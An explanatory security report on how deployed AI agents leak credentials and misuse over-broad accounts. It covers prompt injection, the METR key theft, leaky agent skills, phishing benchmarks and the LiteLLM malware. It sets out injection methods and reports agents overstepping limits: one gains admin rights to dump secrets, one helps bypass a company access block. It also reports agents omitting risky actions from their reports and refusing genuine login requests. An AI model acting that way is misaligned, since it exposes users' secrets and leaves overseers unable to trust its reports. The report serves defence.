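# Secrets in Environment Variables and Over-Privileged Service Accounts in Deployed AI Agents

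## How a deployed agent holds its credentials

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command, querying a database or calling another company's service, and carries them out through tools. A deployed agent is one that an organisation has put to work on real accounts and data, often with nobody watching each step. Almost every system it uses requires a login. The model usually runs on the servers of another company, which uses the key sent with each request to work out whom to bill. The database requires a username and password, and the payment company and the cloud provider each issue their own keys. These logins and keys are called secrets, or credentials, and anyone who presents one gets the access it grants.

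Developers commonly take two shortcuts when they set up an agent's credentials. They put secrets in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and they give the agent an account that can do far more than its job requires. Both habits predate AI agents and worked tolerably well for earlier software, which did what its developers had written. But an agent's next action depends on how the model interprets the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers.

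### From a settings file to a running program

Suppose a developer wants an agent to use a payment service. The developer copies a key from the payment company's web page into a .env file, a plain-text file of names and values. For the live version, the developer pastes a key into a settings page at the hosting company. When the program starts, the platform loads each name and value into the program's environment. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated packages called containers, suggests different .env files for development, testing and production, so a single service can easily have three, spread over several machines. In the same list, Docker urges caution about putting sensitive data in environment variables at all.

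On Linux, the environment is a list of strings of the form name=value. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a program receives this list when it starts, and any child process, meaning a program it launches, inherits a copy. If an agent opens a command shell and the shell runs a download tool, three processes hold the payment key and at most one needs it. A developer can pass a shorter list to the child, but has to remember to do so.

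Linux also presents each process's starting environment as a file. A program must pass a permission check to read this file (described in Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*), but other programs running under the same user normally pass. The file does not reflect later changes that the process makes to its environment. If a program reads its key and then deletes the variable, other programs may still be able to read the key from the file.

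### Why the environment seemed a good place

The usual reference for keeping credentials in environment variables is *III. Config*, a chapter of The Twelve-Factor App, which is a set of rules for building web services. In the chapter's first draft, Wiggins (2011) complained that developers liked to write settings into their code as constants. Those settings included the database password, so everyone with a copy of the code had the password too. The Twelve-Factor App calls separate settings files a huge improvement, but says developers upload them by mistake along with the code and end up with many of them, in different places and formats. An environment variable stays outside the code, works the same way in every programming language, and can be changed without editing the program. Keys are also easy to replace, since on most hosting platforms a developer changes the value and restarts,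 as *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created* points out.

According to the chapter, developers have separated settings from code if they could publish the entire codebase at any moment without compromising a credential. This is a good test of whether someone could get a credential by reading the code. It doesn't cover what the running program might do with the credentials, which was a reasonable omission in 2011. A typical program then read the payment key on a line a developer had written, sent it to the payment company, and did nothing else with it unless the code had a bug or an intruder got onto the machine.

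Operating-system developers were more wary of keeping secrets in environment variables. The documentation of systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, describes the practice as problematic because child processes inherit the variables by default. In a 2018 thread on systemd's mailing list, *Environment-variable security?*, one contributor argued that inheritance is usually no concern because programs that take secrets this way rarely launch untrusted programs. Poettering (2018) objected that inheritance is the default and that almost nothing removes the variables, apart from commands such as sudo that switch to another user.

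The contributor's defence holds only if the program launches nothing untrusted, but an agent with a command tool launches whatever commands the model generates.

### Where the copies go

Ordinary software already copies its environment variables into other places. Docker warns that the variables are often available to all processes, that it is hard to track who has read them, and that they can appear in logs when somebody debugs an error. How-To Geek adds that they can also reach error-reporting services, which are outside companies that receive a description of a program's state when it crashes. A key can end up in either place even if the developer never prints it on purpose.

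Agents can also expose a key through tool output, which enters the model's context. The context is the text a model reads to produce its next output, including instructions, files, earlier messages, and tool results. A model investigating why a payment call fails might propose the command that lists all environment variables, a sensible step that a human engineer might also take. The agent program runs the command as a child process, which prints its inherited copy of the variables, and the agent program adds the printout to the context. From then on, the key normally goes to the model company with every request in that session. If the operator saves conversations, the key is stored there too.

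OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, explains how operators can choose which environment variables, if any, Codex passes to the commands the model proposes. They can also keep an automatic filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The filter is a sensible precaution, but it misses a database password stored under a name like DATABASE_URL, which contains none of those words. Secrets that the filter misses can also end up in logs. According to the same page, when an operator turns on the export of activity records, the record of each tool call includes a snippet of the output.

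Sometimes a developer puts the secret directly into the context. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that sends push notifications. The notification service requires a server key, and the developer makes the key one of the tool inputs that the model must fill in. The model can't fill it in unless the key is in its context, so the developer has the program read the key from the environment and paste it into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context, where any user can ask for it. Auth0 fixes this by removing the key from the tool's inputs and having the ordinary code behind the tool read the variable after the model has supplied the message and recipient.

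That correction works for an agent whose tools are all fixed functions of this kind. Auth0 also concludes that secrets can safely sit on the same machine as the agent, and that even the same process can read them, as long as they stay out of the context. This is too permissive for an agent that can run commands or read arbitrary files, because a single command can copy a secret from the environment into the context.

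Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, arrange the whole path into five stages. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the secret store that their paper tests, and the chain is a piece of reasoning about threats, with no count of incidents behind it. It is still a useful map:

1. Introduction: a message, a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration contains a reusable secret.
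2. Propagation: the context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger: a hostile instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: a token with broad privileges authorises reading, writing, deleting or moving on to other systems.
5. Persistence: a long-lived token goes on working for whoever has it, far from the original agent.

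Kenney and colleagues argue that if the agent never sees the secret, most of the places in the first two stages never receive a copy. The fourth stage is unaffected, because an agent that has never seen a password can still carry out a destructive operation that its account allows.

### What an account is allowed to do

Software generally logs in through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own permissions. Cloud providers bundle permissions into roles, so an administrator can grant one role instead of hundreds of separate permissions. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. A service account key lets the program, or anyone who copies the key, authenticate as that account. Google Cloud explains that people and other service accounts can also authenticate as a service account on its platform. A list of who holds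 each role can therefore omit some of those able to use the role's permissions.

Google's Editor role is a good example of a broad role. It allows read and write access to most of Google's cloud services, according to Tenable's *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account*, a rule from a common security checklist. Administrators often grant it over a project, which is a container for a customer's related resources. Tenable's *The Default Toxic Combination of GCP Compute Engine Instances* explains that the holder can then create, delete and alter almost any kind of resource in the project. The holder can also act as the project's other service accounts, and so use permissions that Editor lacks.

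Developers give broad roles to programs with small jobs mostly because it saves trouble. To write a narrow role, a developer has to know every call the program will make, and each omission causes an error, often on launch day. A broad role avoids these errors. Narrow roles are even harder to write for an agent, because the developer does not know in advance which calls the model will make.

In other cases nobody decides what access to grant. If someone creates a virtual machine on Google's cloud without naming a service account, it can automatically use a default one, which Google Cloud describes as having the Editor role by default. The organisation's policy settings determine whether that role is granted automatically, and Google Cloud strongly recommends turning the automatic grant off. Sharing an account between applications also widens access over time, because any permission the administrator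 adds for one application goes to all the others. Google Cloud also notes that its audit logs record the service account but not the application that used it, which makes it harder to trace an incident to one application.

In security, a credential's blast radius is everything that someone could read, change or destroy by misusing it. It depends on the credential's scope, how long the credential stays valid, and what other credentials it gives access to. If an agent logs in as the database administrator, the blast radius is the whole database, even if the agent has only ever read one table.

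### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard answer to over-privileged accounts is least privilege, one of eight design principles for shared computer systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that narrow privileges leave fewer ways for powerful programs to interact badly, and fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They did not regard any of the eight principles as an absolute rule, but treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble that the system's owners should investigate.

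Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but it also matters on whose behalf the program uses that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

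The case interested Hardy because no line of code had been wrong when its author wrote it. The customer was entitled to name an output file, and the compiler was entitled to write in its home directory. The fault appeared when the engineers gave the compiler that second licence, and to notice it they would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company that ran it, and no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

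Hardy thought that making the compiler reject certain file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and the compiler would have needed changes whenever somebody added another. The engineers tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

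Least privilege would have been only a partial solution. A licence restricted to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but the customer could then have named the statistics file and destroyed that. Hardy therefore reminds readers who want to avoid capabilities that they must protect the statistics file too. Narrow authority reduces what a deputy can do when someone confuses it, but it doesn't prevent the confusion.

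### What changes when a model chooses the action

Hardy's customer had to find a particular program with a particular input, but an agent is easier to confuse. The usual method is prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system could still get approved by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application.

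The title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can fully prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that developers can't make this separation in a language model, because it takes in one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model more inclined to favour its operator's instructions, and marking outside text as data can help, but both try to impose a distinction that the model does not inherently make. He therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He reasons from how models work that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The limited evidence available supports this prediction. Kenney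 and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Liu and colleagues tried ten defences and found none of them robust.

David C writes that when a model's output drives tools, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. If the agent can run commands, the attacker could reach the shell and every environment variable it inherits. David C also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

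An agent can misuse its credentials without any attacker being involved, because the model can misread a request or act on a guess about what an error message means. Developers used to trust environment variables because they had read the code and knew where the key went. An agent with general tools has no such code to review, since the model composes commands as it runs.

### A support agent with four secrets

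In a hypothetical example, an online shop deploys a customer-support agent on Google's cloud. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and drafts refunds, which an employee then approves. It has one tool for querying the database and another for running commands, which the developers added so that it could open attachments and add up figures. Its environment holds four secrets. The shop's code passes the test in The Twelve-Factor App because the developers could publish all of it without exposing those secrets.

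Many people and programs can read all four values. The agent program and every code library it loads can read them. Each command the agent launches inherits a copy, and other programs running under the same user can read the starting environment as a file. Employees with access to the hosting settings can look the values up, as can developers who keep them in a .env file on a laptop. If a command prints the environment, the model company and anyone who reads the saved conversations can also see the values, and so can the customer if the model quotes the printout in a reply.

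| Secret | What the job needs | What the secret allows | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Sending text to the model | Any use of the shop's model account, at the shop's expense | The model company, which receives it with each request |
| Database administrator password | Reading orders and saving draft refunds | Reading, changing or deleting every table, including customers' addresses | Readers of the error logs, if a failed connection prints the login details |
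| Payment key | Nothing, since the agent only drafts | Issuing refunds and reading payment records | The payment company, and the accounts team, whose scripts use the same key |
| Cloud key with a project-wide Editor role | Saving attachments in one storage folder | Creating, altering or deleting almost anything in the project, and acting as its other service accounts | Anyone with the key file that a developer once downloaded |

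Suppose a customer writes in about a late parcel, and below the complaint is a paragraph asking the agent to list its environment variables in the reply so that a technician can trace the fault. The model may well ignore this request. If it complies, the sender gets all four secrets and can use them from any computer the services accept until someone at the shop notices and cancels them. The shop's rule that an employee must approve each refund doesn't prevent this misuse, because the approval step is part of the agent's program and the payment key works without it.

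Suppose the shop had copied Codex's filter, which withholds variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names from commands. The printout would then omit the model, payment and cloud keys, provided the developers had named them conventionally, but it would still include DB_ADMIN_PASSWORD. A command running under the same user might also recover the three keys from the parent process's environment file.

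A different customer honestly reports that an order appears twice and asks the shop to remove the duplicate. The model writes a deletion query whose condition is too broad, and the query tool runs it with the administrator password, deleting thousands of orders. Hiding secrets better would not have prevented this, because no secret leaked. If the agent had used a database account that could only read orders and save drafts, the database would have rejected the command with an error. That account would still let the agent read every customer's orders while answering one customer's complaint, which is more access than the rule from Willison and Bista would allow.

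## Secrets disclosed by the agent itself: the METR key and leaks in routine work

In March 2026 an attacker asked a real agent for a secret, as the customer with the late parcel did in the shop example. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had set up the agent on a personal server. METR (2026) published an account of the theft at the end of August.

### How the attacker got METR's key

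The server was an Amazon virtual machine, and the researcher controlled its agents through a web dashboard. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from plain-language requests. The researcher deliberately made it reachable from the public internet and relied on a Google login to keep strangers out. The server also contained an API key for the account METR uses to access publicly available models. METR does not say whether the key was in an environment variable, a settings file or somewhere else.

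The login check had a fail-open flaw, so when the check broke, the app let everyone in. Nothing alerted the researcher, and for several days anyone who found the address could use the dashboard. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. New sites appear in these logs, so an attacker can search them for names that suggest an AI tool.

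The attacker prompted an agent into revealing its model key. The attacker also added an SSH key (a credential for logging in remotely and running commands) to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen model key to consume about $600,000 in credits. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR did not pay for them.

With the login check off, the attacker typed into the same box as the researcher, and the agent had no way to tell them apart. The attacker didn't have to hide an instruction in a document, as in a usual prompt injection. Training a model to favour its user over outside text doesn't help when the attacker is in the user's place. A model that refused to print the key might not have helped much either, because someone who can log in to a server with an SSH key can often read its programs' files and environments directly. METR does not explain how the attacker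 added the SSH key, but an agent that can run commands can do this on request.

Several days of exposure gave thieves plenty of time. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports on a network of decoy systems that Amazon runs to study attackers. The median time between the launch of a new decoy and the first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Thieves can use the access a model key gives them or sell it. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found the average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled in 2026. Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* describes a campaign that Amazon disrupted in November 2026. The attackers' agents stole keys from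 exposed AI applications and used them to pay for the models that were searching for more keys.

### Why three weeks passed

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the theft sooner. Its staff run large evaluations, so they were accustomed to heavy usage and to error messages, many spurious, about exceeding the model company's rate limits. The internal usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit those limits. Finally, because the credits were free, spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on this kind of key.

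Staff eventually realised that the increase in usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk for investigation. They also replaced every credential on the server, wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the model developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had taken anything besides the one key.

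METR then clarified its rules about putting its credentials on machines it does not own, and introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an application on the public internet. It extended its monitoring, worked to remove meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts to keys where it could. It also shortened the life of some credentials and narrowed some permissions.

The theft could have been much worse if the researcher had held a different key. METR restricts its keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, and this researcher had no access to them. The stolen key worked only on models that any paying customer can use, but it had no spending limit. A cap would have limited the bill even if the model had still revealed the key.

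### Debug output in agent skills

A secret can also reach the model without anyone asking for it. The best evidence comes from agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a new task, such as collecting data from websites. The scripts often run directly on the user's machine, where they can read environment variables and .env files.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, then looked for code that printed, saved or transmitted a credential and for written instructions for the agent to handle credentials unsafely. This left 3,156 candidates.

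The researchers ran each candidate skill in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after planting fake keys in environment variables, settings files and the skill's login options. Every fake key carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could recognise it wherever it turned up. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task where outside content, such as a web page, included an instruction to output the key. Three authors then reviewed the 1,427 skills with suspicious results. They had to read each skill's documentation, because sending a key to the service a skill openly works with is legitimate.

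They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample, and counted 1,708 separate issues. They judged 83 of these skills malicious. The other 437 leaked secrets through carelessness and accounted for 1,371 of the issues.

| Careless practice | Example | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in logs or debug output | A script prints the login token it has just received | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
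| Writing secrets into code, documentation or settings files | A script contains an API key as plain text | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| Passing secrets insecurely | A script puts a password on the command line, where other programs can see it | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in leftover files | A script writes a private key to a temporary folder | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

The percentages are shares of the careless issues. If the malicious skills' issues are included, printed secrets make up 59% of the total.

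Many developers print values to check that a script works. On a developer's own laptop, nobody else reads the output, so a forgotten print command does little harm. When an agent runs the script, the output enters the model's context, so a forgotten command that prints a key exposes it to the model company and to anyone who can get the model to repeat it.

In one skill for Google's office programs, a script prints two tokens after the user logs in. The access token gives temporary access to the account, and the refresh token is used to get a new access token when the old one expires. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox that an attacker could extract the tokens by planting an instruction in outside content.

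Of the 437 careless skills, 200 leaked a key in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run, but at least once when the agent read the planted instruction. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other counts unless normal execution includes runs in which the agent reads a hostile page.

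The study measures how many skills leak, not how many people have lost a key. It counts a skill that nobody installs as much as a popular one, and all of the planted keys were fake. It covers only one marketplace, but others probably have the same problem because the main cause, output that goes straight into the context, comes from how agent programs work.

Keys written into code can stay exposed even after developers remove them from the original project. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a project). A developer can't delete a key from other people's copies, so the key's owner has to cancel it. About 72% of the cases came from projects whose records mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such assistants spread insecure habits,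 but it is weak evidence without the same figure for skills that have no hardcoded keys.

### Whole files and whole environments

An agent can also collect secrets while it looks for something it needs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by the security company NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an environment file containing an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service.

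The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When it then came to a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

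The job needed one value from the file, but the simplest way to find it was to open the whole file, and the project's instructions had sent the assistant there. According to Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer, the assistant repeated the mistake because agents don't retain rules between sessions. Noreika adds that engineers frequently tell assistants to fetch credentials directly. One case from a company with a monitoring product isn't enough to establish how common this is, but it didn't require unusual behaviour from the engineer or the assistant.

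A team might respond by adding "do not read secrets" to the project's instructions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes this instruction as an unenforced preference and recommends settings that block the agent from reading secret files. These settings can still miss a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file, or a script that opens the file itself. Blocking those reads also requires a sandbox that restricts which files the agent's commands can read.

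The NordLayer assistant dumped the environment after an ordinary error, a missing file. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such errors when no attacker is involved. They gave agents simple tasks and simulated faults, such as a missing file, a denied permission or a web page that returned an error. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did at least one thing that a model rated as medium or high severity, such as searching unrelated folders or getting around an access restriction. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the researchers found only one such action. Human experts agreed with the model on 96.5% of the behaviours they checked.

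Most of these actions did not expose credentials, but one run resembled the NordLayer case. An agent that lacked permission to read a file searched the machine and learned from a log that it could run commands with administrator rights. It used those rights to print all the environment variables, which included the value it had been asked to find and the researchers' OpenAI key. The agent returned the value without opening the file.

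The NordLayer assistant reported its mistake, but across all the models and agent programs that Jha and colleagues tested, agents left about half of their medium- and high-severity actions out of the final report to the user. An operator who relies on such reports would not know which keys to replace.

Secrets can also end up back in files from the agent's context. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project's folder. According to Cybernews' *Thousands of secrets are slipping into GitHub through AI coding agents*, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public projects on GitHub. About 2% of the projects exposed a total of 2,539 secrets, including a production database password and an administrator's cloud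 key.

Claude Code tries to prevent this by configuring Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. But the rule is stored only on the developer's machine, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another computer. Secret scanners also often miss these passwords, because a password typed into a command can look like any other word. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that when a secret leaks only through a tool's output, there may be no saved file to scan.

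### Passwords entered on the wrong website

Some agents hold passwords so they can log in to websites for their users, and they must decide which websites should receive those passwords. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models make this decision. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and built genuine login pages and phishing pages, which imitate a genuine page to collect passwords. Each phishing page had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled address or a security warning. The tests ran on a closed system with made-up account details.

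In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent has details for all the user's accounts and must sort through an inbox without being asked to log in anywhere. One email contains either a phishing link or a genuine request. The researchers recorded a leak only if the agent submitted account information to a phishing page. They recorded a false refusal if the agent submitted nothing when the request was genuine.

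| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

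The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the highest leak rate in the directed setting, at 76.7%.

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting, but mostly because it logged in less often overall. Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of phishing cases there, but it also failed to act on 88.3% of genuine requests. Balanced accuracy averages the share of phishing cases where the agent withheld the information and the share of genuine cases where it went ahead. Opus 4.8 scores (98.2% + 11.7%) / 2, or about 55%, compared with 50% for an agent that never logs in.

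Both measures are open to some dispute. In the autonomous setting nobody has asked the agent to log in, so it may be sensible to leave a genuine request to the user. A related test counted how often agents avoided a phishing link and completed the task through the real website. Opus 4.8 never did both, but in 722 of 768 cases it referred the matter to the user, which many users would prefer to an agent that guesses.

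The leak rates also depend heavily on one of the eight warning signs, a page with the correct domain name but no encryption. Nearly every model did worst on these pages. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 submitted information in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled addresses. These cases can reasonably be counted as leaks because someone on the same network could read the password, but most people wouldn't call them phishing. Without them, Opus 4.8's directed leak rate would be about 23% and Sonnet 5's about 10%.

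The trade-off between leaks and refusals also depends on the information the agent is given. The directed figures in the table average four equal groups of cases with different safety instructions. With no safety instructions, Opus 4.8 leaked in 46.9% of phishing cases and refused 18.8% of genuine requests. An instruction to "act safely and use good judgement", which gave the model nothing specific to check, reduced its refusals but raised the leak rate to 53.6%. When the researchers supplied the service's official domain and told the model to compare it with the page's, leaks fell to 12.0% and false refusals to zero. GPT-5-mini's leaks also fell, from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false refusals fell from 25.0% to 1.6%.

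### Relying on the model's discretion

In many of these cases, the secret leaked before the model could withhold it. When a script prints a key, the model company receives it whether or not the model later agrees to repeat it. The NordLayer assistant recognised the problem and gave good advice, but the company still had to replace its passwords.

Discretion is more likely to prevent a leak in the phishing tests, because the agent can look at a page before it submits anything. But an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed when the leak rate is low. Suppose that each phishing email has a 1.8% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.8 in the autonomous setting, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is then 1 − 0.982^100, or about 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that spots one fake page will probably spot close copies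 of it. But a real attacker can drop the approaches that fail and reuse those that work, which wasn't possible with the fixed test cases.

Agents show even less discretion when the user wants them to get around a rule. TechRadar describes a second NordLayer case, in which an employee wanted pages from the company's internal documentation. The assistant's approved connection appeared to block those pages, so the employee asked whether a newly created API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Noreika says that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody has trained them as employees, and that they also sometimes break specific instructions.

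Developers can use a model's caution as an extra safeguard, but they should choose an agent's credentials on the assumption that it will sometimes disclose whatever it can read. Secrets are safest when the agent cannot read them. A credential proxy keeps them out of its reach by using a separate program to add the real secret to the agent's outgoing request. Where the agent must log in to websites, ordinary code can hold the password and submit it only if the page's full address matches the official one. This check would also reject the unencrypted pages that the models usually accepted, and it would apply however urgent the email sounded.

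## Malicious code that reads the environment: the LiteLLM packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agents use to call their models. The code searched each machine it ran on for credentials and sent them to the attackers. It did this without involving a model, so a model's discretion could not have protected the secrets.

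Model companies expect requests in different formats, so a developer who switches models may have to rewrite code. LiteLLM accepts requests in one format and passes them on to any of more than 100 providers. A developer can load it as a library inside an agent program or run it as a gateway, a separate server that handles model requests for many programs. FutureSearch, an AI company, uses LiteLLM to balance quality, speed and cost across many providers, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

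Each provider issues its own key, so a process running LiteLLM often holds keys for several model companies, usually in environment variables. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that holding several keys together makes a gateway valuable to thieves. But Trend Micro doesn't think the attackers set out to target AI systems. They reached LiteLLM through a tool its developers used to check their code.

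### How the attackers got the publishing key

Python developers download most packages from PyPI, a public index. A package's maintainers can publish a new version with a token, and so can anyone who steals it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the theft of their token to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws.

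In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy project and stole an access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, started replacing credentials, but the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy's components, which stole secrets. Trend Micro notes that the normal scan still ran after the theft and produced its usual output, so users saw nothing wrong.

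LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests the code and publishes releases, didn't specify which version of the Trivy scanner to use. All build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and other services. Trivy could therefore read all of these tokens, though it needed none of them.

Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause without qualification. The malicious versions also had no matching release in LiteLLM's public code, which suggests that the attackers uploaded them directly with stolen credentials.

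### What the malicious versions collected

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the gateway component and ran only when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts. Any program run in a Python installation with this version could therefore set off the theft, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

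StepSecurity (2026), which sells monitoring for build systems, decoded both versions and found the same credential-stealing program in each. The program collected:

- all environment variables, and .env files from several common folders
- SSH keys and the credential files of the three largest cloud providers
- access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines
- database password files and package publishing tokens
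- command histories, which can include passwords that somebody typed
- cryptocurrency wallets

The malicious code encrypted the data it collected so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to install a backdoor that checked about every 50 minutes for new programs to run. If it found a Kubernetes token with enough permissions, it tried to install the backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

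### How a bug exposed the theft

The theft was discovered because the malware crashed the laptop of an engineer, who describes the incident in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. The engineer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor started an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. The server depended on LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so the launcher downloaded the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier.

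The malicious file started a second Python process. Because Python ran the file every time it started, that process started a third, and so on, until about 11,000 processes were running and the machine froze. The engineer forced a restart, which also interrupted the backdoor's installation.

The engineer then asked Claude Code to investigate. At first, it described the suspicious command as its own normal way of running things. The engineer didn't believe this and kept asking until Claude Code found the package. Without the bug, the malware could have kept collecting secrets for much longer.

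Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the quarantine that blocked the package. PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records. By its timeline, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, after the shorter windows would have closed.

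The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims because automated systems may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway.

### Every dependency can read every secret

Trivy could read LiteLLM's publishing tokens because they were in the environment where it ran, and LiteLLM could then read its users' secrets for the same reason.

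Operating systems isolate users from each other and, to some extent, programs, but generally not the libraries inside one program. Those libraries share the program's memory and environment, so a library that formats dates can read a payment key as easily as the code that takes payments. Programs that the agent launches can usually read it too. A developer who installs a package therefore trusts its maintainers, and those of everything it depends on, with every secret in the environment, and relies on all of them to keep their publishing tokens safe.

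In the online shop example, suppose the support agent uses a library to open customers' attachments. A malicious version of that library could take all four secrets as soon as the agent started, before any customer had written in. Even thorough tests of the model for prompt injection could miss this attack.

Many of the people exposed to the LiteLLM malware had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions to be installed. One was browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser.

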